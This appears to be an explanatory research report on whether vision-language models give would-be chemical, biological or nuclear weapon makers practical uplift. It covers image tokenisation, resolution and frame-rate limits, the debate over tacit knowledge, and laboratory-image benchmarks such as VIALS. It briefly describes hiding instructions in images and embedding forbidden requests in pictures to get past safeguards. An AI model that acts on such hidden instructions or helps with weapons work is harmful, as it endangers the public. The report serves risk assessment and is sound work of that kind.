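# Vision-language models and weapons misuse: what models can read from images and video, and how to test it

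## How the models handle images and video, and which tasks bear on weapons

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini run on such models, so anyone with a phone can photograph a flask or an instrument display and ask what it shows. In a laboratory this is mostly good. A student whose experiment fails late at night has nobody to ask, and a photograph may show more about the failure than the student could describe.

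The worry is that would-be weapon makers could get the same help. Making a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapon takes practical skill, part of which is tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people do not, or cannot easily, write down. A beginner usually learns it from a skilled colleague who watches and corrects. If a model can do some of the watching and correcting, a would-be weapon maker may no longer need the colleague. How far that is true depends on details, starting with what happens to a picture after the user sends it.

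### From picture to answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by predicting one token after another. The system has to convert a photograph into tokens before the model can process it.

A vision transformer, a common type of image-processing network, divides an image into patches of fixed size and treats them as a sequence, much as a language model treats words (Manea and Libovický, 2025, *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey*). Anthropic's *Vision*, the company's guide to sending images to its Claude models, gives the patch size as 28 by 28 pixels. An image 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high therefore needs 36 patches in each direction, or 1,296 in all.

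An encoder, itself a neural network, then turns the patches into vectors, which are lists of numbers that record what each patch looks like and how it relates to the rest of the picture. The language model cannot use these vectors directly because it learned its own from text, so a third component, the connector, converts them into a form it can use.

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Alibaba built that translator for its Qwen3-VL family of models. The connector is a small two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into a single visual token of the size the language model takes as input. In the first phase of training, the developers adjust only the connector, using about 67 billion tokens of captioned pictures, visual knowledge and images of text. They then train the connector, the encoder and the language model together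 on roughly a trillion more tokens. After this training, the visual tokens from a picture of a thermometer affect the language model in much the same way as the word "thermometer" does.

In symbols, call the picture x, the encoder E and the connector P. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, write the visual tokens z as

z = P(E(x))

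With the user's question q in front of it as well, the language model produces an answer y one token at a time:

p(y | z, q) = p(y₁ | z, q) × p(y₂ | z, q, y₁) × …

The answer in the second line need not depend much on z. If the visual tokens are vague, the model still produces a fluent reply, based on the wording of the question and on what such pictures usually contain. *Beyond Scene Shortcuts* (2026), a study of how models recognise human actions, reports that one model correctly answered 91.5% of a set of multiple-choice questions about video clips, and 37% with no video at all. Some of that 37% is luck, but a score on an image test means little without a text-only control, which is the same test run without the images.

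### What resolution does to small details

Developers cap the number of patches, because every patch costs memory and computing time. A picture above the cap usually gets shrunk before the encoder receives it. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish their rules, and the table applies them to one picture of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, about 8 megapixels. (The sizes for OpenAI's models follow from its rules by arithmetic.)

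| Model and setting | Limit that applies | What remains of the picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | shorter side of 768 pixels | 1,365 × 768 |
| Claude models before 4.7 | 1,568 visual tokens, longer side of 1,568 pixels | 1,456 × 819 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" detail | 2,500 patches of 32 × 32 pixels | about 2,100 × 1,180 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 4,784 visual tokens, longer side of 2,576 pixels | 2,576 × 1,449 |
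| GPT-6 Astra, default | 30,000 patches, beyond which the system rejects the picture | all of it |

If a laboratory balance stands at the edge of that picture and the digits on its display are 20 pixels tall, resizing shrinks them to 7 pixels for GPT-4o and 13 for the current Claude models, while GPT-6 Astra receives them at the full 20. No encoder can restore strokes that the shrinking has blurred together. The lines on a measuring cylinder blur before the digits do because they are only a few pixels apart in the original. An older model's misreading may therefore have come more from resizing than from a lack of understanding, and a current model may not repeat it.

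OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* recommends full resolution for handwriting, dense scans and tiny labels, because small visual signals often get lost otherwise. In *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*, Pola measured the effect for OpenRouter, a company that resells access to models. GPT-5.5 scored 79.0% on MMMU-Pro Vision, a set of university-level questions posed as pictures, at the default setting, and 65.2% at the low setting, which shrinks every picture to fit within 512 by 512 pixels. The 14-point loss is considerable, though smaller than one might fear for pictures that size. This was a vendor's own test of one model, and it used exam questions rather than photographs of a bench.

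Limited resolution does little to stop a person who can hold the phone closer. Anthropic's advice includes cropping a picture before sending it, which works well for users who know which part matters. A beginner may not know, and may photograph the whole bench, leaving the important detail only a few pixels wide. Some models can now run code to crop and enlarge an image themselves, which reduces the need for the user to do it, provided the full-size original is still available.

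Higher resolution does not fix every weakness in how models read images. OpenAI warns that its models may misinterpret rotated images, may struggle with graphs that distinguish lines by colour or dashes, and do badly on tasks that need precise positions. Anthropic says that Claude's counts of many small objects are approximate. These warnings come from product documentation and include no error rates, but they matter for laboratory work, much of which involves counting small objects and reading positions on a scale.

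### What frame sampling does to brief actions

To process video, software usually picks frames at intervals and passes them to the model as a series of still images, discarding most of the footage. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes this method in a model from the Chinese video company Kuaishou. Each sampled frame goes through the encoder as a separate image, with its time written before it as text. Qwen3-VL also uses written timestamps.

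Some leading models do not accept video. OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra* lists only text and images as inputs the model accepts. Anthropic lists only image formats for Claude, and uses only the first frame of an animation. Users of either model can instead extract frames from a video and send them as images. OpenAI accepts up to 1,500 images per request, and Claude up to 600. At one frame per second, that is 25 minutes and 10 minutes of footage, respectively, if the frames are small enough to fit the model's other limits.

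Gemini does accept video. Google samples it at one frame per second by default and warns that this may miss details during rapid motion. According to Google's *Media resolution*, Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 use 1,120 tokens for a still image by default but only 70 for a video frame, or 280 with a setting for small print. If a user films an instrument display instead of photographing it, each frame therefore gives the model a sixteenth of the detail by default.

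If an action lasts d seconds and the software samples f frames per second, the chance that at least one frame falls within the action is d × f, up to a maximum of 1. To guarantee n frames within the action, the software must sample at least n/d frames per second. Suppose a student presses the plunger of a pipette, a handheld device that draws up small measured volumes of liquid, and the stroke takes half a second. At one frame per second, there is a 50% chance that a frame captures the stroke. Even then, a still of the thumb halfway down doesn't show whether it is moving down or up. To guarantee three frames of the stroke, the software would need to sample six frames per second.

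The same is true of real footage. *Rethinking Video Agents* (2026) uses a set of 1,000 questions on short clips of sport, dance, combat and other actions, in which the decisive moment lasts a median of 0.90 seconds. The annotators judged that 693 of the questions needed 8 frames per second and the other 307 needed 24. A minimum frame rate can be sought for any task, and *FastBench* (2026) describes a test, FPS-Bench, in which people look for the lowest rate at which they can still verify the answer. That rate would be very low for watching a solution change colour over ten minutes, but higher for pipetting.

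Faster sampling solves only part of the problem. In *Moment-Video* (2026), a test on momentary events, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 26.9% correct at one frame per second to 38.3% at five, then did slightly worse at eight and sixteen. For 300 of the questions, two annotators also checked whether the frames that the open-weight models received at eight per second contained enough evidence for the answer. For every model, the frames did in at least 278 cases, but the models answered only 21% to 32% of those cases correctly. *Beyond Description* (2025) also reports only marginal gains from higher frame rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and a small Qwen3-VL model. In *Beyond Scene Shortcuts*, doubling the rate from two frames per second to four added about one percentage point on a test of fine movements.

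Developers can set a sampling rate higher than one frame per second. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) also announced a mode in which the model resamples interesting stretches of video more densely. Google reports an improvement of up to 7%, with the biggest efficiency gains on long recordings. Resampling helps most when the first, coarse pass contains a hint of where to look again, and a slip that happens between two frames and leaves no trace gives no such hint.

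### Five kinds of image task

In this section, a task is weapons-relevant if success at it would help someone make or use a weapon, even if it also has harmless uses. The image and video tasks that could matter fall into five kinds, and each kind includes ordinary tasks.

- Identifying equipment or materials. A pupil photographs a pear-shaped glass vessel with a tap at the bottom, and the model names it as a separating funnel.
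- Reading a measurement. A photograph shows coloured water in a measuring cylinder, and the model gives the volume, taken at the bottom of the curved surface.
- Extracting a procedure from a page or recording. A teacher sends a picture of a handwritten page about growing salt crystals and gets back a numbered list of steps. The source could equally be a filmed demonstration.
- Judging whether a result looks right. A pupil tries to separate the dyes of a felt-tip pen on filter paper, gets one brown smear, and asks whether that is what should have happened.
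- Spotting an error in progress. A student films herself drawing up water with a pipette. She presses the plunger past its first stop before dipping the tip, which draws up too much, and the model points this out.

All of these are dual use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a measuring cylinder looks the same whatever the liquid in it is for.

In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue for testing what a model can do instead of testing it against a list of dangerous pathogens. Lists are easy to follow, they write, but go out of date and create an unwarranted sense of security. They also want evaluators to give priority to abilities that could lead to very large harms, such as a pandemic. Their subject is models that work with biological data such as genetic sequences, so their argument supports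 sorting vision-language tests by task instead of by weapon only by analogy. The analogy seems sound, and sorting by task has the practical advantage that researchers can test for an ability using harmless objects such as felt-tip pens. Someone then has to show that success with harmless objects predicts success with dangerous ones.

The image adds much more to some tasks than to others. A person who can photograph the display of a balance can also read it and type the number, so for measurements the picture mostly saves effort. A vessel is a little harder to identify from a description, but a catalogue or an image search is often enough. Extracting a procedure matters more when a recording is the only source.

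If images and video make a real difference to misuse, they are most likely to do so in judging results and spotting errors. To describe a failed result usefully in words, a person must already know which features matter. An experienced chemist would mention that the ink line sat below the surface of the solvent, while a beginner might only say that the result came out brown. A photograph shows the ink line whether or not the beginner noticed it, and a video likewise shows whether the plunger went past its first stop. These tasks also demand the most from a model's vision, because judging results requires seeing small details and spotting errors requires catching brief actions. That makes it harder to get a clear answer about how much images and video contribute to misuse.

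### Neighbouring problems

Generating images is a separate ability from interpreting them, and often belongs to a separate model. Wu and colleagues call interpreting images "reading" and generating them "writing". Anthropic states that Claude can interpret images but cannot create or edit them. OpenAI has separate models for generating and analysing images, though the models that analyse images can call the image generators as a tool. A model that draws a convincing laboratory may be bad at judging a photograph of one. Faked images do harm of their own, but they do not teach laboratory skills such as pipetting.

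An attacker can hide instructions in an image, perhaps as text too faint for a person to notice, so that a model processing the image follows the attacker's wishes instead of the user's. The user is the victim of this attack, whereas in weapons misuse the user is the one asking for help. The two problems overlap when a user puts a forbidden request into a picture to get it past a model. That is a question about safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help.

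Military targeting is a separate issue from whether an untrained person can learn to work at a lab bench. A state that uses image recognition to select targets already has weapons and trained staff. The disputes there concern the laws of war, mistaken identification and how much control humans keep.

### The argument in five premises

With those set aside, the case for concern rests on five claims:

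1. Practical skill, much of it visual, holds back would-be weapon makers.
2. Vision-language models read the relevant images and video correctly.
3. They turn the reading into sound advice.
4. A novice gets further with that advice than with a text-only model and existing material.
5. Safeguards do not reliably prevent it.

If all five hold, these models give would-be weapon makers practical help that they would otherwise lack. The argument depends on every one of them. For example, if a lack of materials, money or motive stops people, and skill hardly matters, then even a model that reads photographs perfectly changes very little.

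A model can read an image correctly and still give bad advice. It might describe the brown smear perfectly but wrongly attribute it to the choice of paper, when the cause was the position of the ink line. Both the reading and the advice can also be partly right. Occasional mistakes need not make the help worthless, because a user can take a second photograph or ask another model. But a confident wrong answer can waste days of a beginner's work, and beginners are the least able to recognise one. How accurate a model has to be therefore depends on how serious its errors are and how soon they become apparent.

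The fourth premise is the easiest to misunderstand. A novice is a person without training in the laboratory work in question, so an excellent physicist may be a novice at growing cells. Uplift is how much more a person achieves with a model than with the other help available, such as the internet. Pannu and colleagues also insist that what counts is the contribution beyond existing technology such as search engines. A randomised trial can measure uplift by giving the model to some participants and not to others.

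For images the comparison needs one more step. Let V be the success rate of novices who can show the model pictures, T the rate of those who can only type, and N the rate of those with the internet alone. Then

total uplift = V − N = (V − T) + (T − N)

Only the first bracket is due to vision. In an invented example, 10% of novices succeed with the internet alone, 25% with a text-only model, and 27% with a model that also takes images. The uplift is 17 points, which might be alarming, but images account for only two of them. Comparing only the full model with the internet would not show whether images account for this little of the uplift or nearly all of it. Restricting image inputs would have almost no effect in this example, but it would help if images accounted for most of the uplift.

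Dual use complicates the fifth premise. A filter that judges a photograph of a measuring cylinder has only the image and whatever text the user chose to write with it. It can err by letting the weapon maker get an answer or by refusing the pupil with the felt-tip pens, and pupils far outnumber weapon makers.

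## Practical skill as a barrier to making weapons

The first premise claims both that a lack of practical skill holds back would-be weapon makers and that much of this skill is visual. The first claim could be true without the second. If the missing skill is tactile, for example, even a model that interprets photographs perfectly will not supply it.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis (2013) quotes him at the start of *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a study of nuclear programmes. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. Most people who can do it could not explain how, and nobody teaches a child to ride with a list of instructions.

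Pipetting also takes practice. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on AI and biological risk, Olvera notes that a written procedure may tell a student to pipette gently, but how gently depends on the liquid, the volume and the pipette. Students sometimes need more than fifty attempts to get it right.

According to Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, the Edinburgh researchers Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". A good manual could give everyone the knowledge that nobody has bothered to write down, but knowledge that can't be written down stays with the people who have it. Much of the argument about weapons is over how much of the skill involved could be written down.

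Harry Collins, a sociologist who began by studying how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, divides tacit knowledge more finely, into three kinds, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. Relational knowledge goes unspoken for no deep reason, perhaps because someone is keeping a secret or an expert doesn't realise what the learner needs to hear. Somatic knowledge is what the body can do, such as balancing. Collective knowledge belongs to a group, and people learn it by taking part in the group's life. For example, Collins argues that a machine can take over much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable.

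Collins thinks people could in principle explain relational and somatic knowledge, but not collective knowledge, as far as anyone can foresee. Such explanations have limited value for learners, since even a complete account of how cyclists balance would not keep a beginner upright. He also stresses that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the learner, who knows only that someone else can make the experiment work.

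### What a camera can and cannot capture

Relational knowledge is the kind a camera captures best. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, the George Mason University researcher describes a case from the Cold War, when Soviet physicists reported measurements of sapphire quality that Western scientists could not match and suspected were invented. The method involved hanging the sapphire from a greased thread, and the British used animal grease. After the Soviet Union broke up, a Soviet scientist visiting a British laboratory showed his hosts that he ran the thread behind his ear or under his nose to grease it with oil from his skin.

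A video of the visitor at work would have shown the trick, unlike a photograph of the hanging sapphire. But a viewer would still have had to realise that touching his ear was part of the technique. Even after learning the trick, the British scientists experimented with it for about a year before they matched the Soviet results.

A camera captures only part of somatic knowledge, because it records the hand's movement but not the force behind it. A video can show how fast a thumb presses the plunger of a pipette, but not the resistance the thumb feels. It may also miss the cue a skilled worker used to decide when to stop, even though it shows how long the step lasted. Video doesn't record smell either, and Olvera reports that experienced workers can smell a contaminated culture before it looks wrong under a microscope. But poor handling often leaves visible traces, such as bubbles in a tube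 or uneven volumes in a row that should match, so a camera can record the effect of a mistake even when it misses the cause.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that biologists sometimes call cells "happy" but cannot easily explain what they mean, which is an example of collective knowledge. Her interviewer asked whether she would worry about a machine that could look at a dish and tell a user whether the cells were healthy. She doubted that such a machine was possible, because someone would have to capture tacit knowledge in a technology. She said a human would always be needed somewhere in the chain.

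That doubt seems too strong. A biologist can sort a thousand pictures into healthy and unhealthy without explaining why, and developers can train a network on the sorted pictures. Polanyi's remark is about what people can put into words, which this kind of training doesn't require. But the network would learn the standards of whoever sorted the pictures, and those may not suit another laboratory or purpose. Testing is needed to find out whether general-purpose models have learned such standards.

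Some causes of failure are invisible even to an expert. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a case from the work of her colleague Kathleen Vogel, in which a young Belgian scientist spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning a single technique for crushing cells to make an extract. He could do it by the end of the year, but not after he returned to Belgium. The scientists thought the water might be to blame, which a photograph would not have shown.

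### The case for a strong barrier

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded from the history of the bomb that if weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would, in an important though qualified sense, have uninvented nuclear weapons. Anyone who wanted to build them again would have to redo much of the inventing.

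Part of their argument is that the plans helped little. They write in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article from the same year, that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of an American bomb in June 1945. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave their work top priority, but copying the bomb took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans took to build the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several British scientists had worked on the first bomb.

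Dennis adds that designers at Livermore, then a new American weapons laboratory, had access to all the explicit knowledge of the older one at Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. He writes that the American laboratories take roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a competent weapons designer.

None of these cases separates the effect of skill from other causes. The Soviet Union had to build a nuclear industry in a country wrecked by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. The Livermore designers wanted weapons completely different from those of Los Alamos and tried new materials and techniques, so their failures are weaker evidence of how hard copying is than they seem. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accept that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

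Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a counterexample in weapon design. In an experiment, Livermore recruited three physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded, but they did not have to manufacture anything, and practical skill matters most in manufacturing.

Consistent with this mixed record, Dennis concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often early on, cost more and take longer, but that the lack is unlikely to stop it.

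The case from biology looks stronger, because living material varies in ways that metal does not. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argues that intangible factors constrain small state programmes and terrorist groups just as they do large programmes. She and a colleague interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. The Americans told her they had needed about two decades to feel they knew enough. A new Soviet institute with leading virologists on its staff needed five years, even with trainers from an older weapons institute.

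In another of her cases, one Soviet institute sent a second institute 400 pages of instructions and a sample. The second institute tried for two years and failed, then asked the original developers to come and work with its staff. With their help it took another three years, and the process that finally worked was different from the written one.

Secrecy makes all this harder. Covert programmes keep their members apart so that none of them can reveal much, but this means a scientist with a problem may not know that a nearby colleague has solved it. Leaders of these programmes also tend to appoint people for loyalty. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says the South African programme at one point had a dentist in charge of one of its facilities.

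These cases show that clever people with good documents can fail for years, but not how much of the failure came from missing skill rather than bad management. Her interviewer worried that the next group might be better run. A language model might also replace some of the colleagues whom secrecy puts out of reach, though it could do that through text alone.

Skill barriers can also weaken over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interprets this example differently. A former student of hers found that the machine automates only the temperature control, and that people still have to solve the problems it creates. These accounts can both be true, because the machine made PCR routine for people with basic training, which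 novices lack.

Revill and Jefferson (2014) argue in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime* that information technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge, but that analysts who ignore such knowledge still get a distorted picture of the threat. In *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014) list six influential policy reports on synthetic biology and biosecurity, none of which uses the term "tacit knowledge". Vogel warns in *Bioweapons proliferation* that existing ideas of tacit knowledge are not good enough to assess the threat or to design specific policies.

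### The RAND argument against it

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that AI safety assessments underestimate the danger when they assume that the need for tacit knowledge will keep people from making biological weapons. The American research organisation RAND published their paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, on 31 December 2025.

*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, defines tacit knowledge as knowledge relevant to a technical project that people cannot easily articulate, and which is no longer tacit once someone puts it into words. Brent and McKelvey then break the supposed barrier into separate capabilities. They argue that people can put each one into words, and that AI models may therefore be able to give guidance on it.

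Some skills that can seem impossible to learn from a book break down into steps that take only a few words to describe. "A feel for the pipette", for example, becomes holding the pipette upright, pressing to the first stop before dipping the tip, releasing the plunger slowly and checking the tip for bubbles. The sapphire trick can be explained in one sentence. Like that trick, some of the sociologists' best examples involve relational knowledge that an expert could have passed on if anyone had thought to ask.

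Written instructions work less well for somatic knowledge. A learner can read "release the plunger slowly" and still release it too fast. The instructions tell the learner what to practise, but the learner still needs practice and feedback.

People use the term "tacit knowledge" loosely. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, classes the knowledge needed for troubleshooting (finding out why a procedure failed and what to change) as partly tacit, but tests it with written questions. Under Brent and McKelvey's definition, knowledge that a written question can capture is not tacit.

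Brent and McKelvey draw their evidence from history and from conversations with AI models. One historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right terrorist, who had no scientific training or teacher but learned difficult chemistry from online sources and built a bomb. According to the University of Virginia commentary, his notes show that besides following instructions, he had to make choices that depended on his circumstances and repeatedly work out what had gone wrong. The other historical evidence is about past efforts to document how to produce viruses.

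Breivik's case shows that demanding practical work doesn't always require an apprenticeship. But it is a single case, chosen because he succeeded. People who tried something similar and gave up leave fewer traces, so his case can't be used to estimate how often such attempts work.

It is also a case from chemistry. Brent and McKelvey assert that his work was easily more complex than laboratory work with animal viruses. Even if they are right, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main concern is unpredictability rather than complexity. With living material, the same steps can give different results with another supplier's ingredients or in another season. A long recipe that gives consistent results may be easier to learn alone than a short one that does not.

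The case also weakens part of the larger argument about AI. The more people can achieve as Breivik did, with the internet but no AI model, the weaker the skill barrier is and the less a model can add. In the notation used earlier, a higher N leaves less room for V − N. His case therefore cannot be cited as proof both that skill is no obstacle and that AI removes the obstacle.

Brent and McKelvey's more relevant evidence comes from their conversations with three 2024 models, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about a demanding piece of virology. They report that the models gave accurate instructions and guidance, and conclude that such models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. The conversations do show that models can put into words a lot of knowledge that sceptics had called tacit, and today's models are much stronger. But correct instructions don't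 guarantee a successful experiment, and Brent and McKelvey could tell whether an answer was accurate, which a novice often cannot.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made much the same objection before their paper appeared. She argued that a tool is only as threatening as the person using it, and that a user without expertise cannot tell whether a failure comes from the tool or from his own technique. This objection would be weaker if a model could look at the failed result and identify the cause, because the user would then need less of the expertise she considers indispensable.

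The first half of the premise therefore seems to hold, but in a weaker form than its defenders sometimes claim. Lack of skill slows people down, makes them fail more often and probably leads some to give up, but it is not an absolute barrier. A lack of materials, equipment or organisation can also stop a project.

### What films and teachers already provide

Uplift is only what a model adds to the help people can already get, which for practical skills includes a lot of video. Universities and equipment makers post free demonstrations of good technique for common tasks such as pipetting, and the *Journal of Visualized Experiments* has published filmed laboratory procedures since 2006.

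A film demonstrates the work, which most written procedures do not. It can show a step that the writer of a procedure would never have thought to include. It also shows that the work can be done. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers this important because scientists who have seen a result are more willing to keep trying until they get it themselves. But she adds that copying what one has seen rarely works straight away. A film also cannot correct the learner's mistakes.

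By one account, people learn tacit skills from a teacher by working side by side for months, often without either of them noticing what has been taught. Courses and laboratory jobs openly offer this kind of training in ordinary techniques, and people who have had it have less to gain from a model. The skill gap is widest for people who cannot find a teacher or cannot let one see what they are doing.

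Anyone can post a photograph of a failed experiment on an online forum and ask strangers what went wrong. The answers may take days, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley observes that a solution from one laboratory often fails in another. Still, people could get this kind of visual troubleshooting before AI. A trial would therefore overstate a model's usefulness if its comparison group could not use films and forums.

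### What images could change

A model that reads images well could therefore help a learner most by correcting mistakes. It could tell the learner within seconds whether a particular attempt has gone wrong, and do so as often as the learner likes.

An invented example shows how much that could help. Suppose a harmless procedure has ten steps, and a beginner gets each one right 80% of the time. If the beginner discovers mistakes only at the end, the whole procedure works in 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of attempts. If the beginner can instead tell after each step whether it worked, and can repeat a failed step once, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole procedure 66% of the time, with no improvement in the beginner's manual skill.

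That calculation assumes that every mistake is visible and that the model never raises a false alarm. If photographs reveal only half of the mistakes, the beginner redoes only those steps, each step succeeds 88% of the time, and the whole procedure works in about 28% of attempts. The benefit depends heavily on how many mistakes are visible and whether the model detects them.

Visible mistakes include wrongly assembled glassware, a colour change that failed to happen, and a spot of mould on a plate of yeast. A beginner may overlook any of these, like the ink line in the felt-tip example. Films help less with such mistakes because they mostly show the procedure going right. Image input could lower this part of the barrier, and video could also help with mistakes that leave no trace afterwards, such as steps done in the wrong order.

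A vision-language model would still be unable to detect pressure, smell or the acidity of the water, except where they have some visible effect. The range of skills involved would also remain a barrier. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley once asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether a terrorist group could produce an anthrax weapon, and he said at first that it would be easy. When she asked him to go through the work stage by stage, he named something else at each stage that the group would have to know. He eventually said that no one person could have all the expertise and that it was perhaps not so simple.

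## How accurately models read scientific images and instruments

The second premise is that vision-language models read the relevant images correctly. Reading an image takes several abilities, and a model may have only some of them. It may recognise a measuring cylinder but misread the volume, or read every label in a diagram but misjudge which parts connect. Models are now fairly good at recognising things and much worse at counting, measuring and comparing them. Much of that weakness disappears when a model can use software to examine the image.

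### A test built from everyday laboratory images

*VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 161 questions about images that life scientists interpret at work. Handshake AI published the study in August 2026 and recruited the question writers from its own network of specialists.

The images include photographs of cells and colonies, gels (slabs of jelly in which molecules separate into bands), family trees of species, and plots from flow cytometry, a technique that measures cells one at a time. Some came from unpublished experiments and others from open-access papers. Software generated a few types, such as the species trees, and experts checked that these were realistic.

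Thirty-one specialists, 87% of them with doctoral-level training, wrote and reviewed the questions, each only in their own field. For each question, one specialist chose an image, wrote the question and gave a reference answer. At least one other specialist then answered it without seeing the reference, and a further reviewer checked that the image was realistic and contained enough information. A question stayed in the test only if the specialists' answers agreed or they reached a consensus.

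The specialists also rated images without knowing which test they came from. They judged that 63% of the VIALS images looked like professional work, compared with 22% of the biology and chemistry images in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

Each model received the images and the question, and had to write a short answer instead of choosing from a list. Another model graded each answer against a reference answer. Human experts independently graded 4,685 answers and agreed with the model's grade in 99.9% of cases. The grading was strict, so a count that was off by one was marked wrong unless the specialists had set an acceptable range.

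Of the ten models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash tied for the highest average score over three runs, 26.5%. The ten exclude one model whose safeguards blocked most of the questions. Every model answered fewer than 17% of the questions correctly in all three runs, and the best answered only about 40% correctly at least once. The top score was 43.5% on species trees but only 21.7% on counting cells and estimating quantities.

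In one question, GPT-5.6 Sol had to count only the outlined cells that lay wholly inside a picture. It applied this rule correctly but counted five cells instead of six. In another question, four of the ten models ranked two bands as equal when one was 5% stronger. The 5% figure comes from densitometry, which measures how dark a band is, and probably few people could judge such a difference by eye.

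According to Lau and colleagues, scientists in the relevant field find the questions straightforward. But the paper doesn't report how qualified people score on the same test (an expert baseline). Lau and colleagues removed questions on which specialists could not agree, which guarantees that specialists can answer the rest. The specialists took 16 minutes on average, including writing a justification, so they were not answering at a glance.

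*MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025) has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. Biologists scored 50.3%, slightly below the best model tested, OpenAI's o1, at 52.8%. Random guessing would have scored 22%. The biologists did badly partly because each knew only a few of the specialisms involved. A beginner would presumably do worse, so a model that falls far short of a specialist may still read some images better than the person asking.

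*BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy of up to 80% on questions about experimental images and plots, but it included only ten such questions. Eight correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 44% and 97%.

### Whether models fail at seeing or at knowing

A model can misread a scientific image because it cannot tell two bands apart, which calls for better vision, or because it does not know what the bands mean, which calls for more knowledge of biology. Lau and colleagues had another model sort the wrong answers by their main cause. Depending on the model tested, 83% to 93% were errors in reading the image, such as miscounting, picking the wrong value, overlooking a feature or misunderstanding how a diagram works. Misapplied scientific principles accounted for only 2% to 6%, and faulty calculation for 4% to 11%.

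This breakdown is less clear-cut than it looks. The model that sorted the errors had only the question, the correct answer and the reasoning behind the failed attempt, without the images. Its instructions also described a counting error as not knowing which objects the method requires one to count, which is partly a gap in knowledge.

Burgess and colleagues instead had three biomedical experts review 30 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, spending at least 45 minutes on each. The experts attributed 50% of the errors to perception, 30% to missing knowledge and 13% to applying general principles too broadly. In one case, the model misidentified some small dark objects in a cell as ribosomes, which are very common in published images. The sample was small, but the experts could see the images.

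It is easier to separate a model's vision from its knowledge if the model is also tested on the same content in words. Guo, Cui and colleagues (2026) did this in *ChemArgus* with competition-level chemistry problems. They wrote a description of what a competent reader would extract from each image, then ran seven models on the problems once with the images and once with the descriptions.

On whole problems, four of the seven models scored 6.5 to 7.7 percentage points lower with images than with descriptions. Claude Opus 5 earned 53.8% of the marks with images and 61.5% with descriptions, while GPT-5.6 Sol earned 23.2% with images and 29.8% with descriptions. The other three models scored higher with images, by at most 2 points.

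Some models therefore lose marks because of poor vision, but this explains only a small part of their failures on these problems. Even with descriptions of the images, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 70% of the marks. Competition problems require long chains of chemical reasoning after the solver has understood the picture, whereas a typical VIALS question is nearly solved once the solver has read the image properly. Troubleshooting at a bench can resemble either kind of problem, depending on what went wrong.

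### What tools change

The strongest evidence that models fail VIALS questions mostly because of perception comes from a second experiment. Lau and colleagues asked the models the same questions but let them write and run code to crop, enlarge, transform and measure the image before answering. In this tool-assisted setting, the models had no internet access, so they could not look up any biology. The table shows how much the results changed. The names in brackets are the software that let each model work in repeated steps.

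| Model | Image only | With tools | Increase in tokens | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (OpenCode) | 24.4% | 65.8% | 139 times | $0.07 → $0.92 |
| Kimi K3 (OpenCode) | 20.9% | 64.2% | 28 times | $0.24 → $0.68 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (OpenCode) | 26.5% | 60.7% | 432 times | $0.01 → $0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | 26.5% | 49.1% | 40 times | $0.04 → $0.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenCode) | 26.5% | 40.4% | 11 times | $0.04 → $0.16 |
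| GLM-4.6V (OpenCode) | 10.8% | 7.0% | 10 times | $0.003 → $0.011 |

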